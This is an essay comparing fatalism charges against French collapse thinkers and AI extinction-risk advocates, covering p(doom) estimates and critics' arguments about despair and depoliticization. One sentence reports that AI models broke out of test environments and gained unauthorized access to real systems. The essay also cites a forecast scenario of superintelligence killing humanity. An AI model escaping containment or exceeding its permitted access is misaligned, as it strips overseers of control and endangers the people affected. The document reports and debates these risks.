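# Charges of fatalism against AI risk advocates and against French collapse thinkers

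## What the French collapse debate and the AI doom debate are about

Collapsology (*collapsologie*) is a French-language movement that studies the collapse of industrial society and prepares for it. AI risk advocates publicly argue that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. The dangers are different, but critics have accused both groups of fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. In France, that argument was most intense between 2015 and 2020, when it was about ecology. It returned in autumn 2026, this time about AI, after a researcher resigned from a leading AI company.

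### The French debate

French writers use "catastrophism" for a way of thinking about politics and technology that starts from the prospect of a coming catastrophe. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy set out its best-known theory in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002). He proposed "enlightened catastrophism", which means treating the catastrophe as a fixed future so that people will act to avoid it.

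Other authors later found a mass readership. In 2015 Pablo Servigne, a French agronomist, and Raphaël Stevens, a Belgian whom *Theories of Global Collapse* calls an "eco-advisor", published *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse") and launched the word collapsology, not entirely seriously. The book had sold more than 100,000 copies by 2021, according to Knobloch's *L'auteur effondriste* (2023). The movement's politician is Yves Cochet, who was environment minister in Lionel Jospin's Socialist government in the early 2000s and co-founded the Institut Momentum, a think tank on collapse. Cochet considers the environmentalism he once practised largely a failure. When a writer for The New York Review of Books asked him about the Green New Deal, he replied, "I don't believe in it for one instant."

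In *Générations collapsonautes*, Citton and Rasmi (2020) reduce the many versions of collapse to one chain of events. Western prosperity depends on extracting resources that nobody renews, while damage to the climate and to other species goes unchecked. Production and distribution are so interconnected worldwide that a failure in one place can spread to all the others. A large shock, such as a banking crash or an interruption in energy supplies, would then bring down the infrastructure. More than half of humanity lives in cities and depends on that infrastructure for drinking water, food and heat, so shortages would follow within days or weeks, then panic, violence and possibly mass deaths.

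Cochet defines collapse as the process after which services governed by law no longer supply most people with water, food, housing, clothing and energy. He expects people to live afterwards at lower population densities and in more self-reliant local communities. Collapsologists predict the end of a kind of society, and much of their work concerns how to live through it.

They draw on the 1972 report on the limits to growth, which a team at MIT wrote for the Club of Rome, and on Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), a study of vanished societies. In *La collapsologie est-elle une science ?*, a talk to a learned academy in Toulouse in December 2022, Igalens credits the movement with bringing scattered knowledge together. He accepts global warming and the loss of biodiversity as scientific certainties, but denies that these two alone could bring down a civilization. He finds the predicted cascade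 of financial and economic failures much less well founded.

Public interest in collapse was intense but brief. In 2019 the founders of *Yggdrasil*, a magazine about collapse, asked the public for 50,000 euros. They raised that in three days and more than 167,000 in total. The magazine closed in November 2022. Its last editorial joked about collapsing before the end and blamed the closure on the pandemic, which had hurt the magazine's finances and made talk of collapse banal.

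Collapse thinkers had critics both on the left and among liberal defenders of progress. The Belgian ecosocialist Daniel Tanuro accused the collapsologists of an "archaic regression" and faulted Diamond for ignoring class and gender and for condescending to non-European peoples. The liberal essayist Laurent Alexandre argued that doomsayers overlook inventions. He told a debate in June 2019 that *The Times* had predicted in 1915, six months before the first motor car, that horse manure would bury London's streets by 1920. In fact, Londoners had been driving cars for about twenty years by 1915. Dupuy also published an attack on the "simplisms" of catastrophist ecology in October 2019, so the French writers on catastrophe do not all belong to one camp.

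### The AI debate

Some AI risk advocates build the technology they fear. The best-known advocates include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work helped make modern AI possible. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also warns that AI could wipe out humanity.

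AI risk advocates fear superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans, both individually and collectively, at nearly every mental task. Engineers train modern AI systems on data and then test what they do, rather than programming their behaviour line by line. Nobody has a reliable way to make such a system keep to its makers' intentions once it outthinks them. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Many advocates also worry about speed. If an AI can design its own successor, and that successor can design the next, the process may escape human control before anyone can correct it.

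What AI risk advocates demand depends on what they fear. In 2023, researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others want companies and governments to agree on a slowdown, and MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

Opponents call all of these people "doomers". In the 2000s, people on internet forums about oil depletion used the word for those who expected shortages to end industrial society, a view very close to collapsology. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Ils prédisent l'apocalypse par l'IA, c'est quoi les AI doomers ?*, traces the present label to internet meme culture and describes a school of thought with followers inside the largest AI laboratories. The word is usually an insult, and it blurs the distinction between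 thinking a disaster possible and thinking it unavoidable.

### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more careful. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

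The timing helped, because over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by Noovo Info, adds that in late July more than a thousand industry employees, including Amodei, had asked Washington to prepare a mechanism for slowing AI development. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to suspend development until the United States had a regulator.

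The resignation got its force from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him admitting that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger judged the risk from current models to be low.

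Coxon's complaint was narrower than many retellings suggest. As Stanciuc points out, he called the companies' safety work inadequate, not a sham. He thought it could not withstand the pressure of a race in which each laboratory expects a less careful rival to win if it stops, and he concluded that no company could responsibly build such systems without state intervention or a coordinated slowdown. solidaritéS's *IApocalypse?!* (2026), an editorial by Antoine Dubiau for a Swiss anticapitalist journal, has Coxon saying that the industry's leaders do nothing to prevent the disaster. That is hard to reconcile with the Agence France-Presse account, in which Coxon considers Anthropic's efforts sincere.

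Much of the commentary in French was hostile, mostly from the left. Clément Pouré, in *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in the trade-union magazine NVO, wrote that research had repeatedly refuted the extinction theory and that the theory lets technology giants steer public debate and regulation. Benoit (2026), in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, argued that the fear attracts investors' money and distracts from energy use and threatened jobs. Fourquet and Cattan (2026), in *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, argued that the real danger is to democracy. Dubiau objected both to people who predict extinction and to people who predict a financial bubble, because he thought both leave out the social relations behind the technology.

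Other journalists set out to explain the dispute. Una Hajdari's guide for Euronews, *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026), places Amodei in one camp and, in the other, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who dismisses such fears. In Pieuvre's *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026), the Quebec news agency Agence Science-Presse acknowledges that AI carries real risks but says no one can calculate the probability of extinction.

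### How the numbers are spread

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is an example of a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Such figures range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at about 95% or more on the present course. In 2024, Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested the names "AGI-wary" for roughly 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80% and "AGI-grim" for anything higher (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), but they have not caught on.

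The figures do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while Hinton's covers thirty years. Yudkowsky's has no date and assumes that nobody stops the race. Agence Science-Presse has a point, because the figures are personal judgements and were not calculated the way an insurer calculates the risk of fire. They still help distinguish people who are given the same label. Hubinger's figure, for example, allows up to a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, which is hard to describe as fatalism.

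### Three statements about a catastrophe

A good deal of the quarrel, in both countries, comes from running together three sentences that sound alike.

"It will happen unless we act" is a conditional warning. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, gives one. It reports runs of a computer model under several sets of assumptions, including larger oil reserves, and the only runs without a collapse were those in which the world gave up growth. Coxon's warning is also conditional, with state intervention or a coordinated slowdown as the way out. So is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

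Cochet comes close to saying that collapse will happen whatever we do. In 2019 he wrote that the collapse of globalized society was possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030, give or take a few years. Servigne and Stevens also call collapse certain, but in their next sentence, quoted in Gillouard's *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe* (2020), they say that admitting this opens the possibility of avoiding its catastrophic consequences. So they are fatalists about the collapse but not about how much people will suffer in it.

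AI risk advocates rarely make this second statement. Soares said in *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) that "we've run out of time", and the article describes him and others as tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". But he was talking about technical safeguards, and he continued to raise the alarm. There are clearer cases among people who hear the warnings. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair two leading researchers warn* reports that the AI researcher François Chollet sometimes hears from people so sure that AI will kill them within ten or twenty years that they have stopped saving for retirement.

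"Treat it as certain so that we act" is a rule for making decisions, and someone can follow it without believing the prediction. The German philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that when a catastrophe that threatens humanity is possible but open to doubt, we should treat it as certain when deciding what to do, because otherwise everyone will pick the forecast that suits them. Dupuy built his own, stranger version of the rule on Jonas's. AI risk advocates have no such theorist, but some of their demands work in a similar way. An open statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. People can sign it without thinking disaster is certain, but they are asking lawmakers to act as if it were until someone shows otherwise.

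Fatalism is the second of these beliefs. A fatalist believes that no action open to us would change the probability of the catastrophe, whereas a pessimist believes only that the overall probability is high.

Suppose someone believes that a treaty would cut the risk from 99% to 10%, but gives the treaty only a 5% chance of being adopted. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.99, or about 95%. This person is as pessimistic as the gloomiest AI risk advocates, but still believes that a treaty would remove about nine-tenths of the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks that nothing can change it is a fatalist, despite the low estimate.

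Despair is a loss of hope that stops a person from acting. It is a state of mind, whereas fatalism and pessimism are opinions about the future, and a person can hold either without despairing. Gillouard's example is the French philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that the social machine of her time would break down. In one sentence of a letter to a pupil, she wrote that no action was possible for them but that they could and must do "positive work" towards a freer civilization, and she continued that work until her death.

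### The charges

Critics bring three charges against people who warn of these catastrophes: that they spread despair; that they depoliticize, by presenting a matter of collective choice as one of necessity, expertise or private conduct; and that they advertise the AI industry by exaggerating the power of its products. The collapsologists faced the first two in full but only a weak form of the third, since no company was trying to cause a collapse. Citton and Rasmi did notice, however, that a large Paris bookshop was using small coloured labels to mark books about the coming collapse as the bookseller's favourites.

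Chollet has compared AI doomers with believers in a coming technological paradise and called both eschatological cults. A search found no authors who compare AI risk advocates with the French collapsologists, so that comparison is this reference's own.

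## The charge that predicting catastrophe spreads despair

Critics in both debates complain that people who hear disaster is coming may stop trying to prevent it, so even a well-meant warning can do harm. This complaint combines a logical claim that acting is pointless if catastrophe is likely, a psychological claim that listeners give up, and a moral claim that speakers are responsible for the effects of their words, even if the words are true. Critics rarely separate these claims, though someone can accept one and reject the others.

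### The complaint in France

Critics worry that predicting collapse encourages *aquoibonisme*, a mood named after the question *à quoi bon ?* ("what's the use?"). By November 2019, collapse was the subject of bestsellers, a television series and a run of opinion pieces in Le Monde. In *Les collapsologues en font-ils trop ?*, published in that newspaper, Vincent (2019) asked whether people who predicted the end of the world ad nauseam were feeding this mood. She said they exaggerated to convince people and frightened them to make them react, and she suspected that this discouraged both the public and its leaders.

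Six French researchers, including the climatologist Jean Jouzel, had written in August that a collapse was possible but not certain, and that the world probably faced a series of partial collapses. People can limit the damage from partial collapses, but they can do less about a single collapse that is bound to come. Thoreau and Zitouni argued in *Contre l'effondrement* (2018) that talk of catastrophe makes sense only if people can avert it, and that the story has to give them something they can act on. In an interview published by IHU Unisinos (2020), Catherine and Raphaël Larrère, who write on environmental ethics, traced collapsology itself to an admission of powerlessness.

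Before collapsology had a name, the essayist Pascal Bruckner made a broader attack on environmentalists in general, including Cochet, who had proposed a "womb strike" to limit births. In City Journal's *Apocalyptic Daze*, he writes of their warnings, "We were supposed to be alerted; instead, we are disarmed." At first, he argues, talk of doom excites people because it brings drama into calm lives. Then they hear it so often, and from such confident speakers, that they get used to the idea of their own disappearance. They even find the certainty reassuring, since at least they know where they are heading.

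Bruckner thinks predictions of catastrophe leave people with nothing to do but perform rituals. The publicity for *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about global warming, warned that humanity had ten years to avert a major catastrophe. Gore then recommended low-energy light bulbs and correct tyre pressure. Bruckner calls such gestures an illusion of action, and he is right that they are far too small for the danger the publicity described.

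But Bruckner's examples fit his thesis badly. He writes that the language of fear has no word for "maybe", yet one of his prophets, the astronomer Martin Rees, gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, and the film's ten-year deadline is a conditional warning. He quotes many people who sound the alarm but offers almost no evidence about the people who hear it. He makes the same argument at book length in *The Fanaticism of the Apocalypse*. Sharman (2013), in *Book Review*, found the book frustrating because it ignores the large body of research on the effects of climate change.

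### The complaint about AI

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made the complaint about AI after reading messages that a Twitter user had shared from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. One member described months of grief, another described six months of panic "to save my family", and another had trouble sleeping and eating. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the people spreading such fears "apocalyptic cults". "Pessimists just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate," he wrote, in remarks that The Decoder collected. He granted that nobody should dismiss a risk merely because it is frightening, and that fear can focus people's energy on finding solutions, but he thought the warnings about AI were having the opposite effect.

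In the same remarks LeCun complained that a small number of radicals, funded by rich and terrified donors, had great influence on lawmakers. People who lobby governments have not given up, though their audience may still despair. His complaints about despair and about lobbying could therefore both be true, but he would be objecting to too little action by the audience and too much by the advocates.

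Chollet, who worked at Google at the time, also mentioned people who had stopped saving for retirement. He had heard from others who saw no need to save because AI would soon bring universal abundance. These optimists do not despair, but they behave the same way as the pessimists, and both groups are certain that AI will transform the world within twenty years. The word "cult" is still in use. Nine days after Coxon's resignation, the philosopher Kathleen Stock published an article titled *The cult of AI armageddon* (2026).

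Some people who take the dangers seriously have a similar worry. They want governments to regulate AI, think governments act under public pressure, and fear that defeatist language weakens that pressure. One of their examples is a comparison between humanity facing AI and Native Americans facing European settlers. They reply that the comparison suggests a helplessness the facts do not support, because the settlers arrived with purposes that nothing Native Americans felt or did could have changed, whereas people are still building AI and can change direction.

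The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has pressed the charge for longest. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he asked, "If humanity is screwed, why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes and disputes the passage. Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that people had to concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. In another essay, he suggested that people keep making such prophecies because those who spread fear seem serious and responsible, while measured people seem naive.

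Pinker returned to the subject in autumn 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, challenged him to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined. The subtitle of his *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) is that the dangers of AI are real "but doomerism may be counterproductive", and in the letter he calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous. In November, he distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opened with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one version of the forecast, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

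Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Anyone who accepts those figures thinks humanity will probably survive. "Humanity is screwed" fairly summarizes only the view that catastrophe is about 95% likely or more on the present course.

### Does a high risk make action pointless?

Even for people who hold that view, the answer to Pinker's question is simple arithmetic. The expected benefit of an action against a catastrophe is the amount by which it lowers the probability, multiplied by the size of the loss:

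expected loss prevented = (risk before − risk after) × loss

Suppose the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8 billion), whether the risk fell from 95% to 94% or from 10% to 9%. An action is pointless only if it leaves the risk unchanged.

A critic could answer that each percentage point of risk is harder to remove when disaster is nearly certain. Suppose an effort halves the odds of catastrophe. If the risk is 95%, the odds fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, which lowers the risk to about 90.5%, a reduction of 4.5 percentage points. The same effort would lower a 10% risk to about 5.3%, a reduction of 4.7 points, and a 50% risk to about 33%, a reduction of 17 points. If efforts work like this, they do reduce the risk less at 95% than at 50%, but they reduce it about as little at 10%, and few people think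 a 10% chance of extinction is too small to bother with.

A high risk does reduce the value of actions that pay off only if the world survives. A pension has a twentieth of its usual expected value for someone with a 95% chance of dying before retirement, and nine-tenths for someone with a 10% chance. The people who wrote to Chollet therefore reasoned correctly, but from a belief that most AI risk advocates reject.

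Pinker's argument has some force. He asked why anyone who expects the end would give up the convenience of fossil fuels. A person convinced that AI will kill everyone by 2040 has little reason to protect the climate of 2080. Near-certainty about one danger can therefore weaken the case for working on another, but the argument does not weaken the case for working on AI.

People may arrive at 95% because they have considered every remedy they can think of and expect each to fail. They may then also believe that no available action would lower the risk. The imaginary pessimist of the previous section thought that a treaty would cut the risk from 99% to 10% but had only a 5% chance of adoption. A campaign that raised this chance to 6% would lower the overall risk by 0.01 × 0.89, or 0.89 percentage points, which means about 71 million fewer expected deaths. To call the campaign pointless, the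 pessimist would have to believe that it could not change the treaty's chance of adoption, and that judgement about politics does not follow from a high p(doom).

### Do listeners give up?

Few people respond to bad news by calculating expected deaths, so the arithmetic is not an adequate reply to LeCun. But he and Chollet offer only anecdotes, and Pinker's survey is weaker evidence than it looks. The passage about it gives no figure for respondents who were less worried about the future, so readers cannot tell whether gloom explains the responses. People can also both look after their families and campaign. The PauseAI member who panicked for six months "to save my family" was on a campaign group's server.

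Pinker also cites a statement he found on a website by Elin Kelsey, an environmental communicator, that a quarter of Australian children expect the world to end before they grow up. *A Detailed Critique* traces the figure from the website to a paper and then to an older report. It also disputes Pinker's claim that few writers on technological risk have given much thought to the psychological effects of predicting doom, and lists writers who have.

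The French debate has its own stories of distress. After finishing *Comment tout peut s'effondrer*, a reader named Amandine spent two months in anguish, unable to sleep, and sobbed in the supermarket queue. Masset (2019), in *Entre sidération et déni des crises écologiques*, asks whether she then joined the climate marches or prepared for hard times on her own, but nobody knows. Masset, who wrote the study for Etopia, a think tank close to Belgium's French-speaking Greens, objects that critics infer a catastrophist book's effect from the book itself. Finding out whether it paralyses people requires following its readers over time. A project to do that had begun in 2019 but had no results yet.

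She can point to cases where shock led to action. Rob Hopkins, who started the Transition Towns movement of communities preparing for life with less oil, reorganized his working life after a lecture by an oil geologist and a documentary about the end of cheap energy. The political scientist Luc Semal spent several years studying such groups and found that fear led people to deliberate. In Totnes, in south-west England, residents drew up a plan for a future with little imported energy and had to decide where their alcohol would come from. They could replant cider orchards, which take years to bear fruit, sow grain to have beer sooner, or keep the land for food and firewood.

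The sociologist Alexandra Bidet looked at online groups for people who expect collapse. One such group, on Facebook, had 17,500 members by June 2019. She told Vincent that the prospect of disaster led people in these groups to explore together the concrete relationships they depend on, rather than demobilizing them. The philosopher Alexandre Monnin added that this prospect pushes people out of their routines and sometimes out of their jobs.

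These findings refute the idea that predictions of catastrophe always paralyse people, but they cannot show how often this happens, because Semal and Bidet studied people who had joined groups. A reader who gives up after one book does not attend meetings in Totnes and probably does not post in a group for long.

Masset's account of when fear leads people to act and when it doesn't is more useful than either set of stories. Fear is unpleasant, so people try to reduce it, either by dealing with the danger or by dealing with the feeling. They deal with the danger if they believe that an action would help and that they can take it. Otherwise they play the danger down, discredit the person who warned them, or trust that a new technology or the government will take care of it.

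Some people have more of that confidence than others. Masset compares Jacques Crahay, president of the main employers' federation in Wallonia, with a secondary-school pupil or someone in a repetitive job. After reading the collapsologists, Crahay began to argue publicly for a sustainable economy, but the same book may only worry the others. Isolation also makes paralysis more likely, while belonging to a group makes people feel more capable. Masset therefore wants every frightening talk to end with a discussion of what the audience can do. The experiments she cites support adding such advice, although they found that frightening messages work best for one-off acts, and protecting the environment requires lasting changes of habit.

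Bruckner sees small gestures as superstition, but she thinks that sorting rubbish may help people see themselves as people who act, and so lead them to do more. She admits that scientists have not yet confirmed this.

On her account, AI risk advocates have a harder task than the collapsologists. Someone who fears shortages can learn to grow food or get to know the neighbours, and will see results. People worried about superintelligence can write to a legislator or join a protest, but a few companies and governments make the decisions. LeCun's worry is therefore plausible for listeners who are alone and see nothing they can do, although the messages that prompted it came from people who had at least found company.

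### Acting when the catastrophe is certain

Servigne told the magazine Télérama that believing in irreversible catastrophes does not prevent people from acting. *Collapsologie*, a set of lecture slides that links to the interview, lists "potentially counterproductive" among the reproaches against the movement. Servigne's reply is sound if the catastrophe can be more or less severe. Masset explains that some warming is already unavoidable, but every effort, from sharing losses more fairly to restoring damaged land, will soften the shocks. In her view, people do not need assurance that a disaster will not happen, as long as they believe there is still something to save. Dupuy disagreed with the collapsologists on this point and thought they had to leave open the possibility that the catastrophe would not occur.

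Someone certain that AI will kill everyone cannot prepare for the catastrophe as Servigne proposes, because there would be no survivors to help. The only options left are to lower the probability of extinction, if it is below 100%, or to act well for its own sake. The philosopher Clive Hamilton, who has written on climate change, says he would plant a tree even if he knew the earth would disappear tomorrow. Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity" expresses a similar idea, though he meant that people should keep working to improve the odds, however poor.

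### What speakers answer for

The philosopher Pierre Charbonnier made the moral claim by asking the collapsologists what they had to say to the people struck by Cyclone Idai in Mozambique in 2019. He asked whether they could tell those people that facing a catastrophe was a matter of inner development. Vincent ends her article with Charbonnier's demand that the collapsologists take responsibility for the consequences of their announcements. Cochet's publisher made the charge harder to rebut by putting a red label on the back cover of his 2019 book. The label warned that the idea of collapse was a hard drug, quickly habit-forming, and that few readers would come away unharmed.

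The harm can be serious. At a meeting of climate activists that Masset describes, a woman said that an acquaintance's son had died by suicide, and that the prevailing pessimism, some of it about ecology, had made him more fragile. She asked the others to think about how they spread the collapsologists' ideas. Nobody can attribute such a death to a single cause, least of all from a second-hand account, but speakers with large audiences know that some of their listeners are vulnerable.

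The usual reply is that people should hear frightening news if it is true. Hamilton thinks the climate is now so alarming that lying to people about what may happen is no longer ethically justifiable. Semal sees a choice between watering down the diagnosis and stating it while looking for forms of action that leave room for fear. AI risk advocates also put truth first. Alexander (2026) began his reply to Pinker, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, with whether the danger is real. He argued that each generation of AI models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just below human ability. Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models of the day would improve much, but they did.

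This reply is strong. If the danger is real and people can reduce it, staying silent can also harm people, and those who reassure the public are as responsible for what they say as those who alarm it. But the reply defends only claims that the speaker has grounds to believe. Someone who has evidence only that a collapse is likely cannot claim to be telling the truth by calling it certain. Cochet's certainty about a date around 2030 is open to that objection in a way that Hubinger's "more than 10%" is not.

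Even when a prediction is true, the speaker must still decide whom to tell and how. Kelsey, in the remark that Pinker borrowed, objected to inviting scientists into classrooms to tell seven-year-olds that the planet is ruined. Children of that age can do almost nothing about it, so the warning frightens them without benefiting them. With adults, a speaker can seem too calm. After the historian of science Naomi Oreskes gave a lecture on climate change, a listener complained that she had described a serious problem without seeming worried, or even angry. Oreskes then began to speak about her fears in public.

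## The charge that catastrophe talk takes choices out of politics

The charge that catastrophe talk takes choices out of politics differs from the charge that it spreads despair, though many critics make both. A warning can move people to act and still leave them with less to decide. Citizens who submit to emergency rule have not given up, and neither has a family that moves to the country to grow food before the supermarkets run out, but they have stopped arguing with other people about how society should respond.

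Antoine Chollet and Felli developed this charge in *Le catastrophisme écologique contre la démocratie*, published in the journal VertigO in 2015. (Antoine Chollet is a political theorist, not the AI researcher François Chollet.) They define democracy minimally, as the people's ability to decide their common affairs and make their own laws. They accept that the ecological crises are serious. They accuse nobody of plotting, because they think catastrophist language has this effect whatever the speaker's conscious politics.

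Speakers can take a choice out of politics in four ways. They can declare the outcome inevitable. They can speak of a single threatened "humanity", which hides who causes the harm and who suffers it. They can invoke an emergency that leaves no time for debate and gives power to experts. Or they can direct people towards private or inner preparation. Few speakers do all of these, and emergency is hard to reconcile with inevitability, since there is no reason to hurry if nothing can change the result.

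### Declaring the outcome inevitable

Frightening predictions have sometimes led to legislation. In their interview with André (2020), Catherine and Raphaël Larrère give the example of late nineteenth-century foresters who claimed that an axe in the forest could cause a flood. Deforestation does its damage slowly, so the foresters made it sound faster to frighten the state into acting, and the state passed laws on replanting mountainsides.

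The Larrères think the collapsologists present the catastrophe as a reality to which people can only adapt. Cochet cites his own time as a minister as proof that governments can do nothing. If he is right, citizens who press the state to act are wasting their time. Raphaël Larrère compares this with Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative. In a review of the couple's book for the French Ministry of Agriculture, Bruno Hérault reports a further objection, that collapsologists describe the Earth as a system too complex to predict and then predict a single outcome.

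In a July 2019 article in Le Monde, reprinted in the anthology *Dossier Collapsologie*, Cochet, Servigne and the journalist Agnès Sinaï wrote that they expected the planet to cross a climatic threshold between 2020 and 2040. They argued that physical evidence made a collapse plausible, but that two features of human psychology made it a political certainty. The first is that the disaster is too vast for anyone to imagine. The second is that people who learn it is near ask only whether they would change their lives if enough others did, so everyone waits for everyone else.

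The point about waiting does not support the three authors' conclusion that politics must fail, because politics can solve the problem they describe. Suppose that each of 100 households would give up its car once 60 others had done so. No household will go first. But if a city council gets the first 60 to do it, with a tax or better buses, the other 40 will follow, and then every household has a reason to stay without a car. The households are stuck because nobody coordinates them, and coordinating people is one of the main things governments do.

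Julien Wosnitza, who wrote a book on why everything will collapse, says that voters would throw out any government that took drastic measures, so there is no solution. Jérémie Cravatte, a sympathetic critic who first greeted talk of collapse with relief, quotes him in *L'effondrement, parlons-en* (2019) as an example of what collapse writers call lock-ins, the social, technical and political obstacles that supposedly make structural change impossible. Cravatte accepts that someone may doubt whether the necessary changes will come, but he objects to the claim that they cannot. Many collapsologists also describe acceptance of the collapse as the last stage of mourning. Cravatte points out that a campaign to take over the energy companies would then count as "bargaining", an earlier stage, and so as a form of denial. People who disagree therefore appear to confirm the diagnosis.

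Cravatte's best example is a financial crash, which many collapsologists expect to set off the general collapse. Large banks hold capital worth only about 5% of their balance sheets, so a sharp fall in the value of their assets can bankrupt them and spread losses to other institutions. Cravatte accepts this, but says someone then has to decide who pays. It could be small firms and poor people, through bankruptcies and public spending cuts, or it could be the banks' largest shareholders, and the two decisions lead to very different societies. Tanuro makes the same point about the bubble in fossil-fuel shares in *La collapsologie, une impasse réactionnaire* (Treillet, 2020), an article for the journal of the campaign group Attac. He says no law of nature requires the rest of society to pay when the bubble bursts.

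Opponents of an economic system can also take comfort in believing that it will inevitably fall without them. Cochet has said that geology will kill capitalism. In 2018 the historian of science Jean-Baptiste Fressoz compared this attitude to that of Marxists in the 1970s who waited for capitalism to collapse under its own contradictions. He thought fossil capitalism was in its prime. According to climatologists, keeping warming below 2°C would mean leaving in the ground two-thirds of the oil, gas and coal that companies could profitably extract, so these fuels will not run out in time to save the climate. Fressoz wanted ecologists to fight for the collapse of the fossil-fuel economy instead of waiting for it.

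In the AI debate, critics usually accuse risk advocates of treating the development of AI, rather than disaster, as inevitable. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes *The AI Con*, a book by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, which calls doomers and boosters two sides of the same coin. According to the book, both believe that the development of AI is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will ultimately do good if people play their cards right.

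That fits the companies caught in the race that Coxon described, but not the advocates who want a ban, since there is no point in asking a legislature to forbid something that nobody can prevent. MIRI believes that companies could build superintelligence and that governments could stop them. Bender and Hanna doubt the first belief and call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. If they are right, the advocates are seriously mistaken about technology, but they are still not fatalists about politics.

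In *Down with AI doom* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, attacks technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it. She says this idea makes change seem inevitable when it is a choice. She criticizes the message that people must get on board or be left behind. When her institute asked people in Britain about AI, 70% felt that avoiding it would be difficult or impossible. Despite its title, the piece does not discuss warnings of extinction, and many AI risk advocates could adopt its argument unchanged.

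### Speaking for one humanity

Chollet and Felli begin with the People's Climate March of 2014. Nearly 300,000 people walked through New York, including trade unionists, scientists, religious groups and representatives of indigenous peoples, with the UN Secretary-General at their head. One official poster showed a child at the edge of a precipice, and another the Statue of Liberty under the waves. Chollet and Felli found it hard to identify any clear demand that the marchers shared. The marchers were united by their rejection of a terrible future.

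The authors think such unity has a political downside. When a threat faces all humanity and no identifiable agent causes it, people have nobody to oppose. Democracy depends on open division between interests, but a supposed common interest replaces that division. People then blame consumerism, materialism or "Western thought", and hardly anyone asks who owns the factories and decides what they will produce.

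Cravatte argues that a collapse would not affect everyone equally. During the siege of Paris in 1870, many of the city's poor died of shortages and smallpox, while the rich went on eating meat in expensive restaurants, down to the last animals from the zoo. He expects future scarcity to be just as unequal. The Larrères add that different shocks hit different places. A stock-market crash would hurt the industrial countries far more than Burkina Faso, while a drought would hurt Burkina Faso far more, but a story about the collapse of everything hides these differences.

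Fressoz calls collapsology an ecology for the rich. Climate change, he writes, is caused by the rich and mainly harms poor people in poor countries, which helps explain why so few people in rich countries act. He doubts that people learn much from disasters. Cyclone Bhola killed at least 300,000 people in 1970 in what is now Bangladesh, and few people elsewhere remember it. The 2003 heatwave killed 70,000 people in Europe, and he asks what that changed. The introduction to an interview with him, *De-intellectualising Criticism is Fundamental to Moving Forward* (2025), similarly criticises the word "Anthropocene", the proposed name for a geological age shaped by humans, because it attributes to the whole species the harm caused by particular economic and colonial relations.

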